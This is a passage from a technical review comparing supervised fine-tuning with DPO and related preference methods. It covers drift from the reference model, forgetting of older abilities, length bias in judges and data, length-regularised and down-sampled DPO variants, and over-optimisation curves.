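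Beta alone doesn't determine how far a model moves, either. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter Pythia drifted much further than the larger Pythia models at the same values of beta, and that models trained with IPO generally drifted less than those trained with DPO. In the table above, however, the larger model drifted more.

Neither paper can show whether DPO drifts more than SFT, because both measure drift from the SFT model.

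### Changes inside the network

KL divergence measures changes in a model's outputs. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) instead measured changes inside the network. They used SFT and DPO, both with LoRA, to train the same starting model, Qwen3-1.7B, to call software functions.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. They ran 500 passages of general text through each model and recorded which pairs of features, one from a given layer and one from a later layer, were active together. They kept the 10,000 most strongly linked pairs and calculated how much this set differed between models, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They also compared runs that differed only in random seed.

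| Method | Training steps | Distance from starting checkpoint | Distance between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 29 | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO | 12 | 0.032–0.034 | 0.030–0.033 |
| DPO | 29 | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| DPO | 60 | 0.032–0.037 | 0.029–0.033 |

After 29 steps, SFT had replaced about 300 of the 10,000 links and DPO about 170. Across four runs of each, the ranges don't overlap, which would happen by chance one time in 35.

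The learning rate for DPO was a tenth of that for SFT, and training both for the same number of steps does not make up for the difference in step size. Only SFT used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they compared two standard recipes, not the two losses alone.

DPO's distance hardly grew between 12 and 60 steps, probably because the measure has a floor of about 0.03, so the lack of growth does not rule out the low learning rate as the explanation. Many links are nearly tied for a place among the top 10,000, and any small change alters which ones are included. Recalculating the links on a different type of graphics processor changed the set about as much as a new random seed did. DPO's true effect may be small, but this measure cannot determine its size below the floor.

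A larger distance also does not necessarily mean a greater loss of ability. With SFT, most of the lost weight came from links to a single feature, which responds to numbers, spaces and formatting marks. Tests of whether the altered features had taken on a different causal role after SFT gave mixed results.

DPO's effect was easier to see in Tülu 3, which used far more data. By the same kind of measure, SFT moved Llama 3.1 8B by 0.33 and the DPO stage moved it by another 0.20, so a full-scale DPO stage can change a model considerably. These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because there is only one checkpoint for each stage and the stages differ in data and training length.

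### Shifts in length, correctness and safety

Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, used a more practical measure of drift. They tested whether DPO shifts the length, correctness and safety of answers, each of which can be scored separately from the preference. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B. A positive shift means answers became longer, more often wrong or less safe.

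| Dataset | Basis of the preference | Attribute | Pairs where the chosen answer is worse | Shift after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness | Length | 57% | +20 characters |
| Reddit summaries | Human choice | Length | 58% | +1 character |
| GSM8K | Detail of explanation | Errors | 71% | +5.9 points |
| ARC | Reward model score | Errors | 58% | +1.9 points |
| Math-Calc | Amount of calculation | Errors | 56% | +2.6 points |
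| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Safety cost | 2.5% | −0.003 |

The direction of the shift depends on the data. For each dataset, Liu and Yan added up how much worse the chosen answer was than the rejected one in some pairs, and how much better it was in the rest. By comparing the two totals before training, they correctly predicted which datasets would produce an upward shift. When they removed every pair with a worse chosen answer, the shift on GSM8K reversed to −13.8 points, but the model also learned far less of the preference.

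The paper repeats only the HelpSteer2 test, which concerns length, on other models. The shift was +59 characters for Qwen 2.5 7B, +18 for a DeepSeek model based on Llama, +92 for Mistral 7B and +34 for Qwen3-8B. The paper gives both +20 and +59 for Qwen 2.5 7B with ordinary DPO, so the direction of the shift is more reliable than its size.

Liu and Yan calculated these figures from the two stored answers in each pair, not from newly generated text. They averaged the answers' attributes, weighting each answer by how likely the model was to produce it rather than the other. A model that had moved nearly all its probability to answers outside the pairs could therefore still get a normal score.

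The comparison did not include an SFT model. SFT on the same chosen answers would probably shift the attributes in the same direction, because it would train the model to copy the longer or less accurate answers directly. The study is therefore good evidence that DPO's tie to the reference model does not stop the model from learning faults in the preference data, but no evidence that DPO learns more of them than SFT does. Liu and Yan also tested C2-DPO, which makes the tie stricter by limiting how the two probabilities can change. It kept the length shift near zero, but the model's average preference for the chosen answer rose only from 45.4% to 45.7%, compared with 56.6% for ordinary DPO.

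### Forgetting older abilities

Drift matters most when it causes catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of existing abilities when a model learns a new task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared forgetting under SFT and GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that scores groups of new answers. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, trying dozens of settings, and tested each model on six benchmarks of older abilities. GRPO improved the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. SFT matched those gains only by losing older abilities, and the loss was sharpest after training on mathematics. GRPO ran without its usual KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, so that penalty cannot explain the difference.

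The best predictor of forgetting was KL(starting model ‖ trained model), measured on prompts from the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image network that could be trained to completion. In the image network, changes in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, and changes in the activations 52% to 55%. This is another reason not to read the distances in Chen and colleagues' study as amounts of forgetting.

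The same network shows why SFT drifts further. Its task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. If the network already tends to answer "4" to a picture of a 4, training it on the label "0" forces a change that the task does not require. SFT on arbitrary correct labels caused a lot of forgetting. When the researchers instead picked the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the problem was the distant labels rather than the SFT loss.

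To find out whether rejected answers also protect a model, they compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data from elsewhere | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |
| The model's own new answers | SFT-style training on correct ones: less forgetting | GRPO: less forgetting |

SimPO, a preference method that trains on fixed pairs as DPO does, behaved like SFT, so contrasting preferred and rejected answers did not by itself prevent forgetting. Training on the model's own answers did prevent it, whether or not incorrect answers were included. Unlike DPO, however, SimPO has no reference model, so this experiment doesn't test whether DPO's tie to its reference model helps.

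*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, but in its experiments the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold. It found that training on data that comes only approximately from the current model can reduce forgetting, which would take less compute than sampling new answers at every step.

Forgetting under SFT also depends on how closely the model resembles the source of its training answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-32B generated the SFT answers for two smaller models. Gemma-3-12B, which is from a different family, forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B. The Qwen model trained with SFT also scored higher than the reinforcement learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a science test outside the training data.

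### How much of SFT's forgetting is poor tuning?

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that researchers usually choose the SFT settings that score highest on the new task, and that these settings often cause needless forgetting. They dispute the explanation that SFT causes forgetting because other people or models wrote its training data. When they trained Qwen 2.5 7B to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points on older abilities. On chemistry questions, choosing the settings with the best new-task score gained 2.2 points on that task and lost 7.1 on older abilities. For the worst case of SFT forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*, in which Llama 3.1 8B was trained on general-knowledge questions, they found SFT settings that matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss.

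Good tuning did not always solve the problem. On questions from the American bar exam, the best compromise for SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9. Self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own answers with guidance from a copy that has seen the example answer, gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4. With losses limited to 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 and self-distillation gained 18.5.

These results weaken the case against SFT but do not overturn *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many settings and compared the best trade-offs. They saw the sharpest forgetting after training on mathematics, which Joshi and colleagues did not use as a new task. Together, the findings suggest that training on answers from other sources makes forgetting more likely, and that a high learning rate makes it much worse.

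### Does the tie to the reference model protect other abilities?

DPO appears to preserve a model's abilities well in two studies. Song, Swamy and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback, and its average on five benchmarks rose from 65.1 to 65.3. Geng and colleagues found that DPO maintained Llama models' scores, while SFT on the same weak answers lowered them.

The first result is weaker than it looks because the researchers trained only the last four layers, and four of their five benchmarks can be scored by comparing fixed answer options. Joshi and colleagues found that scores on such tests barely change even when a model forgets badly, and that most of the damage appears when it has to write code, solve mathematics problems, follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. On GSM8K, the only one of the five benchmarks that requires written solutions, the score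 fell from 74.9 to 73.6. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, it fell from 8.10 to 7.75 out of 10, while HyPO, which explicitly penalises drift, kept it at 8.09. A constraint applied to the model's own answers may therefore preserve more of its original ability than DPO's does.

DPO can also damage a model's existing abilities. Tülu became much easier to prompt into giving unsafe answers after DPO training on preference pairs from two small Qwen models.

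The learning rate is a simpler explanation for much of DPO's apparent safety. Researchers often set it 10 to 25 times lower for DPO than for SFT, and Joshi and colleagues showed that lowering it can remove most of SFT's forgetting. Features that the chosen and rejected answers share also largely cancel in a DPO step, so the step does less to teach the model another writer's style, and neither this effect nor that of the learning rate depends on the reference model.

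Joshi and colleagues leave DPO as an open question, but their method would suit it. Researchers could train the same starting checkpoint on the same pairs with SFT, DPO and a version of DPO that has no reference model, trying a full range of learning rates for each. They could then compare how much performance each method loses on older written tasks for the same gain on the new one. If ordinary DPO lost less than the version without a reference model, the benefit would come from keeping the model close to the reference. If the two versions lost the same amount and both lost less than SFT, the benefit would come from training on the rejected answers.

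## Answer length

One visible change after preference training is often that a model's answers get longer, which can inflate its win rate. Length bias has three possible sources:

- **The judge** may favour longer answers whatever they contain.
- **The preference data** may have chosen answers that are longer on average than the rejected ones.
- **The training method** may turn a small difference in the data into a large one in the model's answers.

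A biased judge inflates the measured gain without changing the model, while the other two sources change the model's answers. One source can also contribute to another. When Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on pairs labelled by GPT-4o, its answers were about 200 characters longer than when the labels were based on model size. They suspect that the GPT-4o labels reflected its own preference for longer answers.

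### How much judges favour length

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five model judges on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers at −0.12.

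Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including several released in early 2026. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, and was 0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B, the most biased judge in Soumik's test. But the two tests measure different things. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, which differ in quality as well as length, and a single set of judging instructions. Their result is a reason not to assume that every current judge rewards length, but it does not show that the GPT-4 judges used in most of the older experiments were unbiased.

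Four of Soumik's five judges had a stronger bias towards formatted text over plain text with the same content. Correcting for length does not remove that bias.

### Comparing answers at equal length

Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length in their 2020 experiment on Reddit summaries by fitting a logistic regression to the human comparisons. It predicts which summary people prefer from two things, which model or person wrote each one and how their lengths compare:

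P(A preferred to B) = σ( score of A's writer − score of B's writer + c × log(length of A / length of B) )

The regression estimates the writers' scores and the length effect c together. When two summaries are equally long, the logarithm is zero, so the predicted preference between them depends only on the writers' scores.

Controlling for summary length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's win rate over human-written summaries from about 70% to about 65%. The model kept about two thirds of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

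Correcting for length may remove some of the real difference in quality. On news articles, the RLHF summaries averaged 175 characters and the supervised ones 127. An extra 100 characters was associated with a quality rating 0.87 points higher for the RLHF summaries, but only 0.38 points higher for the supervised ones. If labellers were only rewarding length, the two increases should be similar, so the RLHF model probably used the extra length to add more useful content.

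Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, built a similar regression for AlpacaEval 2, adding a term for the difficulty of each prompt and limiting the effect of very large length differences. To test it, they asked a GPT-4 model to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. The model's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval 2's ranking of 38 models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

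Answer length can change conclusions about preference training. A Mistral model trained with DPO, scored on the best of 16 samples, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for an older GPT-4 model whose answers were less than half as long. After a correction for length, both had win rates of about 30%.

Length still somewhat affects the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing only the requested length moved one Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Many published gaps between training methods are smaller than these six points.

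### Length in the preference data

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured the length of answers in two public datasets. The table gives the lengths in tokens.

| Dataset | Chosen, average | Rejected, average | Standard deviation, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 | 13.9 |
| Assistant dialogue | 79.6 | 75.7 | 74.0 |

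In both, the gap is small compared with the ordinary variation between answers. The gap can be much larger in newer datasets. Before filtering, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the *Olmo 3* pairs that a GPT model had judged. Curci and colleagues found that length was the most prominent difference between chosen and rejected answers when the same two models wrote every pair.

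### Why the contrast extrapolates

The Reddit summaries in the data, chosen and rejected together, average about 36.6 tokens. The chosen summaries alone average 37.9, less than 4% more, and SFT on them trains the model towards that length. When Park and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO instead, its answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. Many were longer than almost anything it had trained on, and lower values of beta produced longer answers.

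The difference comes from what each loss rewards. SFT trains the model to match the chosen summaries, so once its own are as long as those, making them longer raises the loss. DPO learns from the differences between chosen and rejected answers. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) analyses a simple model that scores answers by adding up weighted features, and notes that DPO can lower its loss by giving weight to any feature that helps predict the chosen answer, even one that has nothing to do with the preference. With a positive weight on length, the score keeps rising as answers get longer, so if 38 tokens score higher than 35, then 70 score higher still, as in the experiment with bold headings.

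Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO's end point gives a sense of the scale. Suppose the chosen and rejected summaries are independent draws, their lengths and the starting model's all follow bell curves of the same width, and length is the only thing the model learns. The average length then rises by

SFT: (chosen average − rejected average) / 2

DPO: (chosen average − rejected average) / beta

| Training | Increase in tokens | New average |
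|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen answers | 1.35 | 38 |
| DPO, beta 0.5 | 5.4 | 42 |
| DPO, beta 0.1 | 27 | 64 |
| DPO, beta 0.05 | 54 | 91 |

These figures show how a gap of under three tokens can nearly double the length of an answer. They are not forecasts, because in real training the model also learns other things and training usually stops before the end point.

The bias is hard to spot in the training data. Park and colleagues compared length with the reward implied by the DPO model, beta × D(answer). Among answers in the dataset the two were almost unrelated, but among the DPO model's own answers length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward. This may be because, by the calculation above, 14 extra tokens at a typical length would add only about 0.2 to the reward, which other differences between answers easily hide. The same slope gives a large bonus to answers much longer than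 those in the data.

DPO can exaggerate brevity too. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, used short reference answers as the chosen responses and a model's own answers as the rejected ones. DPO cut the model's answers from 28 words to 15, even though about two thirds of the rejected answers agreed with the reference on the facts.

Separate reward models are also biased towards longer answers. Stiennon and colleagues tested theirs on pairs in which an editor had improved a summary while making it shorter. People preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

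### Length-regularised DPO

Park and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty, alpha × length, from the reward in the RLHF objective and then derive the DPO loss again:

1. The best possible model now gives each answer its reference probability × exp((reward − alpha × length) / beta), rescaled to sum to one.
2. Solving for the reward gives beta × D(answer) + alpha × length, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.
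3. The prompt term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, as it does in ordinary DPO.

The result is

loss = −log σ( beta × ( D(chosen) − D(rejected) ) + alpha × ( length of chosen − length of rejected ) )

The length term is meant to lower the loss when the chosen answer is longer. Length already accounts for part of the preference in such a pair, so the model has less to learn from it. With alpha at 0.05, a pair whose chosen answer is 20 tokens longer starts with a margin of 1 and a weight of 0.27, instead of the usual 0.5. If the chosen answer is 20 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73.

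The penalty made answers much shorter, though still slightly longer than the SFT model's. With GPT-4 as the judge, win rates rose a little on dialogue and fell a little on Reddit summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, getting similar win rates with shorter ones is a good result.

Low-beta runs with the penalty wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO at a beta of 0.5, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. Their KL divergence from the reference model was also significantly higher. Length and KL divergence were only weakly related overall, so matching two models on one does not match them on the other.

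The course of training suggests that length is easy to learn first. On dialogue, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the SFT model's answers within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and drift kept growing. The regularised model improved steadily for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, answers little more than half as long and less than 40% of the drift. However, length correction does not prevent over-optimisation in general.

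*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by the developers of the Ling models, found that a fixed penalty on answer length helped control verbosity but risked penalising the long answers that complex tasks need.

### Does adding up tokens create the bias?

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that biased data are only part of the cause. D(answer) is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer contributes more terms to the margin. They conclude that DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one and underestimates it when the chosen answer is shorter, and therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the chosen answer is longer.

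Their remedy, SamPO, counts the tokens in the shorter answer, picks that many at random from each answer, and computes the margin from those alone. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect on D(chosen) − D(rejected) when the rejected answer has 100 tokens. In the "rising" column, training has raised the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.05 and each rejected token by 0.02. In the "falling" column, it has lowered the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.02 and each rejected token by 0.05.

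| Tokens in chosen answer | DPO, rising | DPO, falling | SamPO, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 8 | 1 | 3 |

The quality gap per token is the same throughout, so length does distort DPO's margin. The direction depends on whether probabilities are rising or falling, and in DPO they often fall. A large margin also reduces a pair's weight in training, which works against Lu and colleagues' explanation, although a long chosen answer still contributes more tokens to each step. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) measured the DPO loss on 1,000 pairs and found that it was larger when the chosen answer was longer, which matches the falling column. Pairs with a high loss get more weight, so this would also favour longer answers.

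Lu and colleagues' best evidence comes from splitting UltraFeedback into 27,000 pairs with longer chosen answers and 27,000 with shorter ones. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model that averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks. DPO raised the average to 51.0 when trained on the pairs with longer chosen answers, but lowered it to 40.6 when trained on the pairs with shorter ones. SamPO kept the average at 49.7 on those same shorter-answer pairs, so the way DPO adds up tokens must have contributed to the drop.

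The difference in token counts between chosen and rejected answers does not explain all of the extra length. SamPO samples equal numbers of tokens from both, but a model can still learn whatever else distinguishes long answers from short ones. On the full dataset, DPO lengthened Tülu 2's answers from 262 to 372 tokens, and SamPO still lengthened them to 339. On Reddit, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's (69.5 tokens against 53.8). In Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment with short chosen answers, SamPO shortened the model's answers to 2 words.

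Combining DPO with an SFT loss on the chosen answers gave mixed results. On dialogue, this hybrid beat the SFT starting model 86% of the time with answers of 41 tokens, while DPO alone won 74% of the time with 250 tokens. On Reddit, the hybrid won only 46% of the time and DPO 61%. Imitating the chosen answers seems to keep outputs short, but it can also limit improvement.

### Training a model to hit a requested length

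When models are trained to meet a requested answer length, most of the improvement comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Controlled Diversity*, Schenke and Baumann (2025) added a length requirement to each prompt, such as a number of characters or a speaking time, and set it to match the example answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT for three epochs, then used that model as the starting point for each of three other methods.

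| Training | Average deviation from the requested length |
|---|---|
| None | 108% |
| SFT, three epochs | 6.05% |
| SFT, then DPO | 4.64% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 3.12% |
| SFT, then PPO | 7.16% |

SFT removed 94% of the length error. Compared with SFT alone, DPO improved the average but did worse on two of the four kinds of length requirement. ORPO, whose loss includes an SFT term, was the only method to improve on all four. PPO had a quarter as many training examples as DPO and ORPO, so its result is not a fair test. SFT does well here because the prompt states the right length and the example answer has that length. Ordinary preference data have no such instruction, so a model has to infer how long an answer should be from which answers were preferred.

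### How much of the advantage survives

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and DPO from the same instruction-tuned models, using a length-controlled judge. SFT trained on UltraFeedback answers with the highest rating. DPO used the same kind of answer as its preferred examples and answers rated at least two points lower as its rejected ones. GPT-4o judged the resulting models' answers against those of two opponents. The table also includes Lu and colleagues' test of adding DPO to an SFT model. Leads are in percentage points of win rate.

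| Model and opponent | Length, SFT | Length, DPO | DPO's raw lead | DPO's length-controlled lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 13B, AlpacaEval 2 baseline | 262 tokens | 372 tokens | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o | 2,417 characters | 2,173 characters | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, older GPT-4 | 2,417 characters | 2,173 characters | −9.2 | 15.5 |
| Mistral 7B, GPT-4o | 1,804 characters | 1,465 characters | 0.9 | 1.7 |
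| Mistral 7B, older GPT-4 | 1,804 characters | 1,465 characters | 8.9 | 8.5 |

DPO made Tülu 2's answers much longer, but about 90% of its lead remained after adjusting for length. In Tsai and colleagues' runs, DPO's answers were shorter than SFT's, so extra length cannot explain its lead. SFT had lengthened both models' answers, probably because it trained them to imitate longer ones.

The large apparent reversal in the third row is unreliable. The correction raised the DPO model's win rate by 12 points and lowered the untrained Llama's by 13, although their answers differed in average length by only 64 characters. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the leads against GPT-4o are small enough to be due to chance.

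In another test on Tülu 2, Lu and colleagues removed the extra length during training instead of correcting for it afterwards. They used Park's length-regularised DPO, which produced answers of 250 tokens, slightly shorter than the SFT model's. Its length-controlled win rate was 13.4%, compared with 10.0% for SFT and 15.0% for ordinary DPO, so about two thirds of the gain remained without any added length. That is close to the share that remained in 2020.

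Preference training can also improve results substantially while shortening answers. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), an SFT model won 9.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user prompts, and its answers averaged 1,254 tokens. After DPO, it won 38.5% and averaged 921 tokens. With length regularisation, it won 28.7% and averaged 731 tokens, so the further shortening may have removed useful content.

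Preference optimisation's advantage over SFT is sometimes small after controlling for answer length. In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiments, where the SFT model was trained on the best answers, DPO's length-controlled lead was at most 0.7 points.

Length correction is least trustworthy when answers become extremely long. Tsai and colleagues also repeated DPO-style training for three rounds, each time on new answers that GPT-4o had rated. Mistral's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 6.8% to 18.4%, but its answers grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. So few of its answers were close to GPT-4o's in length that the regression had to extrapolate how the model would do if it wrote less.

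There is little evidence from human judges. Lu and colleagues had 30 annotators mark answers from a 72-billion-parameter model as acceptable or not. The annotators accepted 70.0% of answers from the SFT model, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. Lu and colleagues did not report the lengths of these answers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain at equal length.

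## When more preference training makes the model worse

Over-optimisation occurs when, past some point, further training on the preference signal lowers the quality that the signal stands for. In the dialogue experiment by Park and colleagues, DPO's win rate peaked within the first tenth of an epoch, while the model's answers kept getting longer. A study that stops DPO at its peak may therefore rank DPO and SFT differently from one that trains for three more epochs.

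### Over-optimisation and overfitting

A model overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new examples of the same kind. The usual check is to hold back some preference pairs and see whether the loss on them rises while the training loss keeps falling. Over-optimisation comes from a mismatch between the training signal and the goal, so a reward model can give higher and higher scores to answers on new prompts while people like those answers less and less.

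Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat overfitting and over-optimisation as cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The measure in overfitting is the score on a limited sample of examples, while in over-optimisation it is a stand-in for human judgement that would be imperfect even with unlimited prompts.

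Overfitting and a loss of quality can each happen without the other. *Zephyr* (2023), the report on a 7-billion-parameter chat model, describes DPO runs in which the model ranked every training pair correctly after one epoch, a clear sign of overfitting. This did not hurt performance on two conversation tests, and the best version had three epochs of DPO. In contrast, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw quality fall during the first pass through the data, before any pair was repeated.

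### The curves of 2020 and 2022

Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO models against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, labellers liked them less, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with the labellers' choices. One heavily optimised model had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised model. For a 48-token summary, that is more than 5 nats per token, which means the optimised model was about 180 times as likely as the supervised model to produce a typical token.

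Optimising for a worse measure stops improving quality sooner. The researchers also sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, which counts word overlap with the human-written summary. Quality peaked with fewer samples, and at a much lower level, than when they selected summaries with a reward model.

Tracing such curves with human judges is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a fixed substitute:

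1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of people.
2. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers.
3. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a language model against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling.
5. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

The gold score rose and then fell as optimisation against the proxy continued. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Four times as many comparisons gave a substantial gain, but four passes over the same comparisons gave none.

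PPO drifted much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much optimisation different methods have done. The warning also applies to SFT and DPO, because two models with equal drift may be at very different points on their own curves of performance against drift.

Random errors in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved noise, optimisation would be partly wasted on the noise, but the gold score would still rise. For it to fall, the proxy must stop tracking the gold score on answers unlike those in the training data. For example, the proxy might keep giving higher scores to longer answers well beyond the point where length helps, which is the same kind of error that produced 81 bold headings.

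### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether preference training can still make a model worse when, as in DPO, there is no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three losses and seven values of beta. Every model first had SFT on human-written summaries, then one epoch on 92,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

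The losses differ in what happens once a pair has a large margin:

| Method | Loss for one pair | Effect of a large margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(margin) | Keeps widening the gap, ever more weakly |
| SLiC | 1 − margin, or 0 if the margin exceeds 1 | Stops at a margin of 1 |
| IPO | (margin − 1)² | Pulls the margin back towards 1 |

For all three, the summaries' win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with settings that allowed large divergence did best after about 25% of the data, then declined as divergence kept growing. At 128 pairs per update, 25% of the data is about 180 updates, and the learning rate took the first 150 to reach its full value. The exact peak is uncertain because the researchers tested only a few checkpoints per run.

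DPO and SLiC performed similarly, while IPO was less prone to over-optimisation, which is consistent with its lower drift. SLiC's stopping point may have little effect when beta is low. For instance, at a beta of 0.01, a margin of 1 requires the gap between the two log-probabilities to widen by 100.

Over-optimisation was worst in the smallest model, which also drifted furthest. It reached lower win rates and started to decline almost immediately, whereas the largest model showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' 2022 finding that language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same drift, but they held the reward model fixed while changing the language model. In DPO, the same network is both the language model and the implicit reward model, so a smaller network makes both smaller, and small reward models also did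 worse in the 2022 experiments.

Correcting for length with Park and colleagues' penalty did not solve the problem. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still improved and then got worse, and the penalty may even have made the decline worse. At low drift, the penalised model did worse than the ordinary one. Length is therefore only one of the features that a model can over-optimise.

Each win rate comes from 256 prompts, with a standard error of about 3 points, so the evidence is the repeated pattern rather than any single dip. The researchers found similar trends with Gemma 2 2B on assistant dialogue. However, they sampled all summaries at a temperature of 1, and a lower temperature might have hidden part of the decline.

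### The fitted law and its peak

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula described their PPO results, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fitted the same one to their win rates:

R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of KL(trained ‖ reference), R is the gain in quality, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. A higher a means faster improvement at first, and a higher b means an earlier decline. The peak is where the slope is zero:

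1. The slope of R is a − b × log d − b.
2. Setting it to zero gives log d = a/b − 1.
3. The peak is therefore at d = exp(a/b − 1).
4. Substituting this back into the formula gives a gain of b × d at the peak.

The gain returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is about 2.7 times the value of d at which the gain peaks. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the KL divergence there is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, whatever the values of a and b.

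The next table uses invented constants, a = 12 and b = 5, with R in percentage points of win rate.

| d | KL divergence | Gain in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 17.1 |
| 4.06 (peak) | 16.4 | 20.3 |
| 6 | 36 | 18.2 |
| 8 | 64 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 144 | −5.1 |

In this example, the model has made 84% of its peak gain by the time it has drifted a quarter as far as it does at the peak. Stopping somewhat early therefore gives up little of the gain, but training far past the peak can leave the model worse than when it started.

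The formula describes the results but doesn't explain them. It fitted the 2024 win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The formula cannot hold very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

Gao and colleagues used the formula to estimate the gain from fresh data, which helps because it covers answers that the model now writes. Suppose developers split the same total distance d into k equal rounds and collect new comparisons before each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain rises by b × d × log k. With the invented constants, one round to d = 8 gains 12.8 points, while two rounds of 4 gain 40.5. Real gains would be smaller, since win rates have a ceiling and each round probably leaves less to improve.

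### Why answers outside the data are the likely cause

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute the decline to answers that appear in none of the training pairs. Each pair constrains only how much more likely one answer should become relative to the other, so their dataset of 92,000 pairs supplies 92,000 constraints. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token answers. For nearly all of these, the only constraint is that the probabilities of all answers must sum to one.

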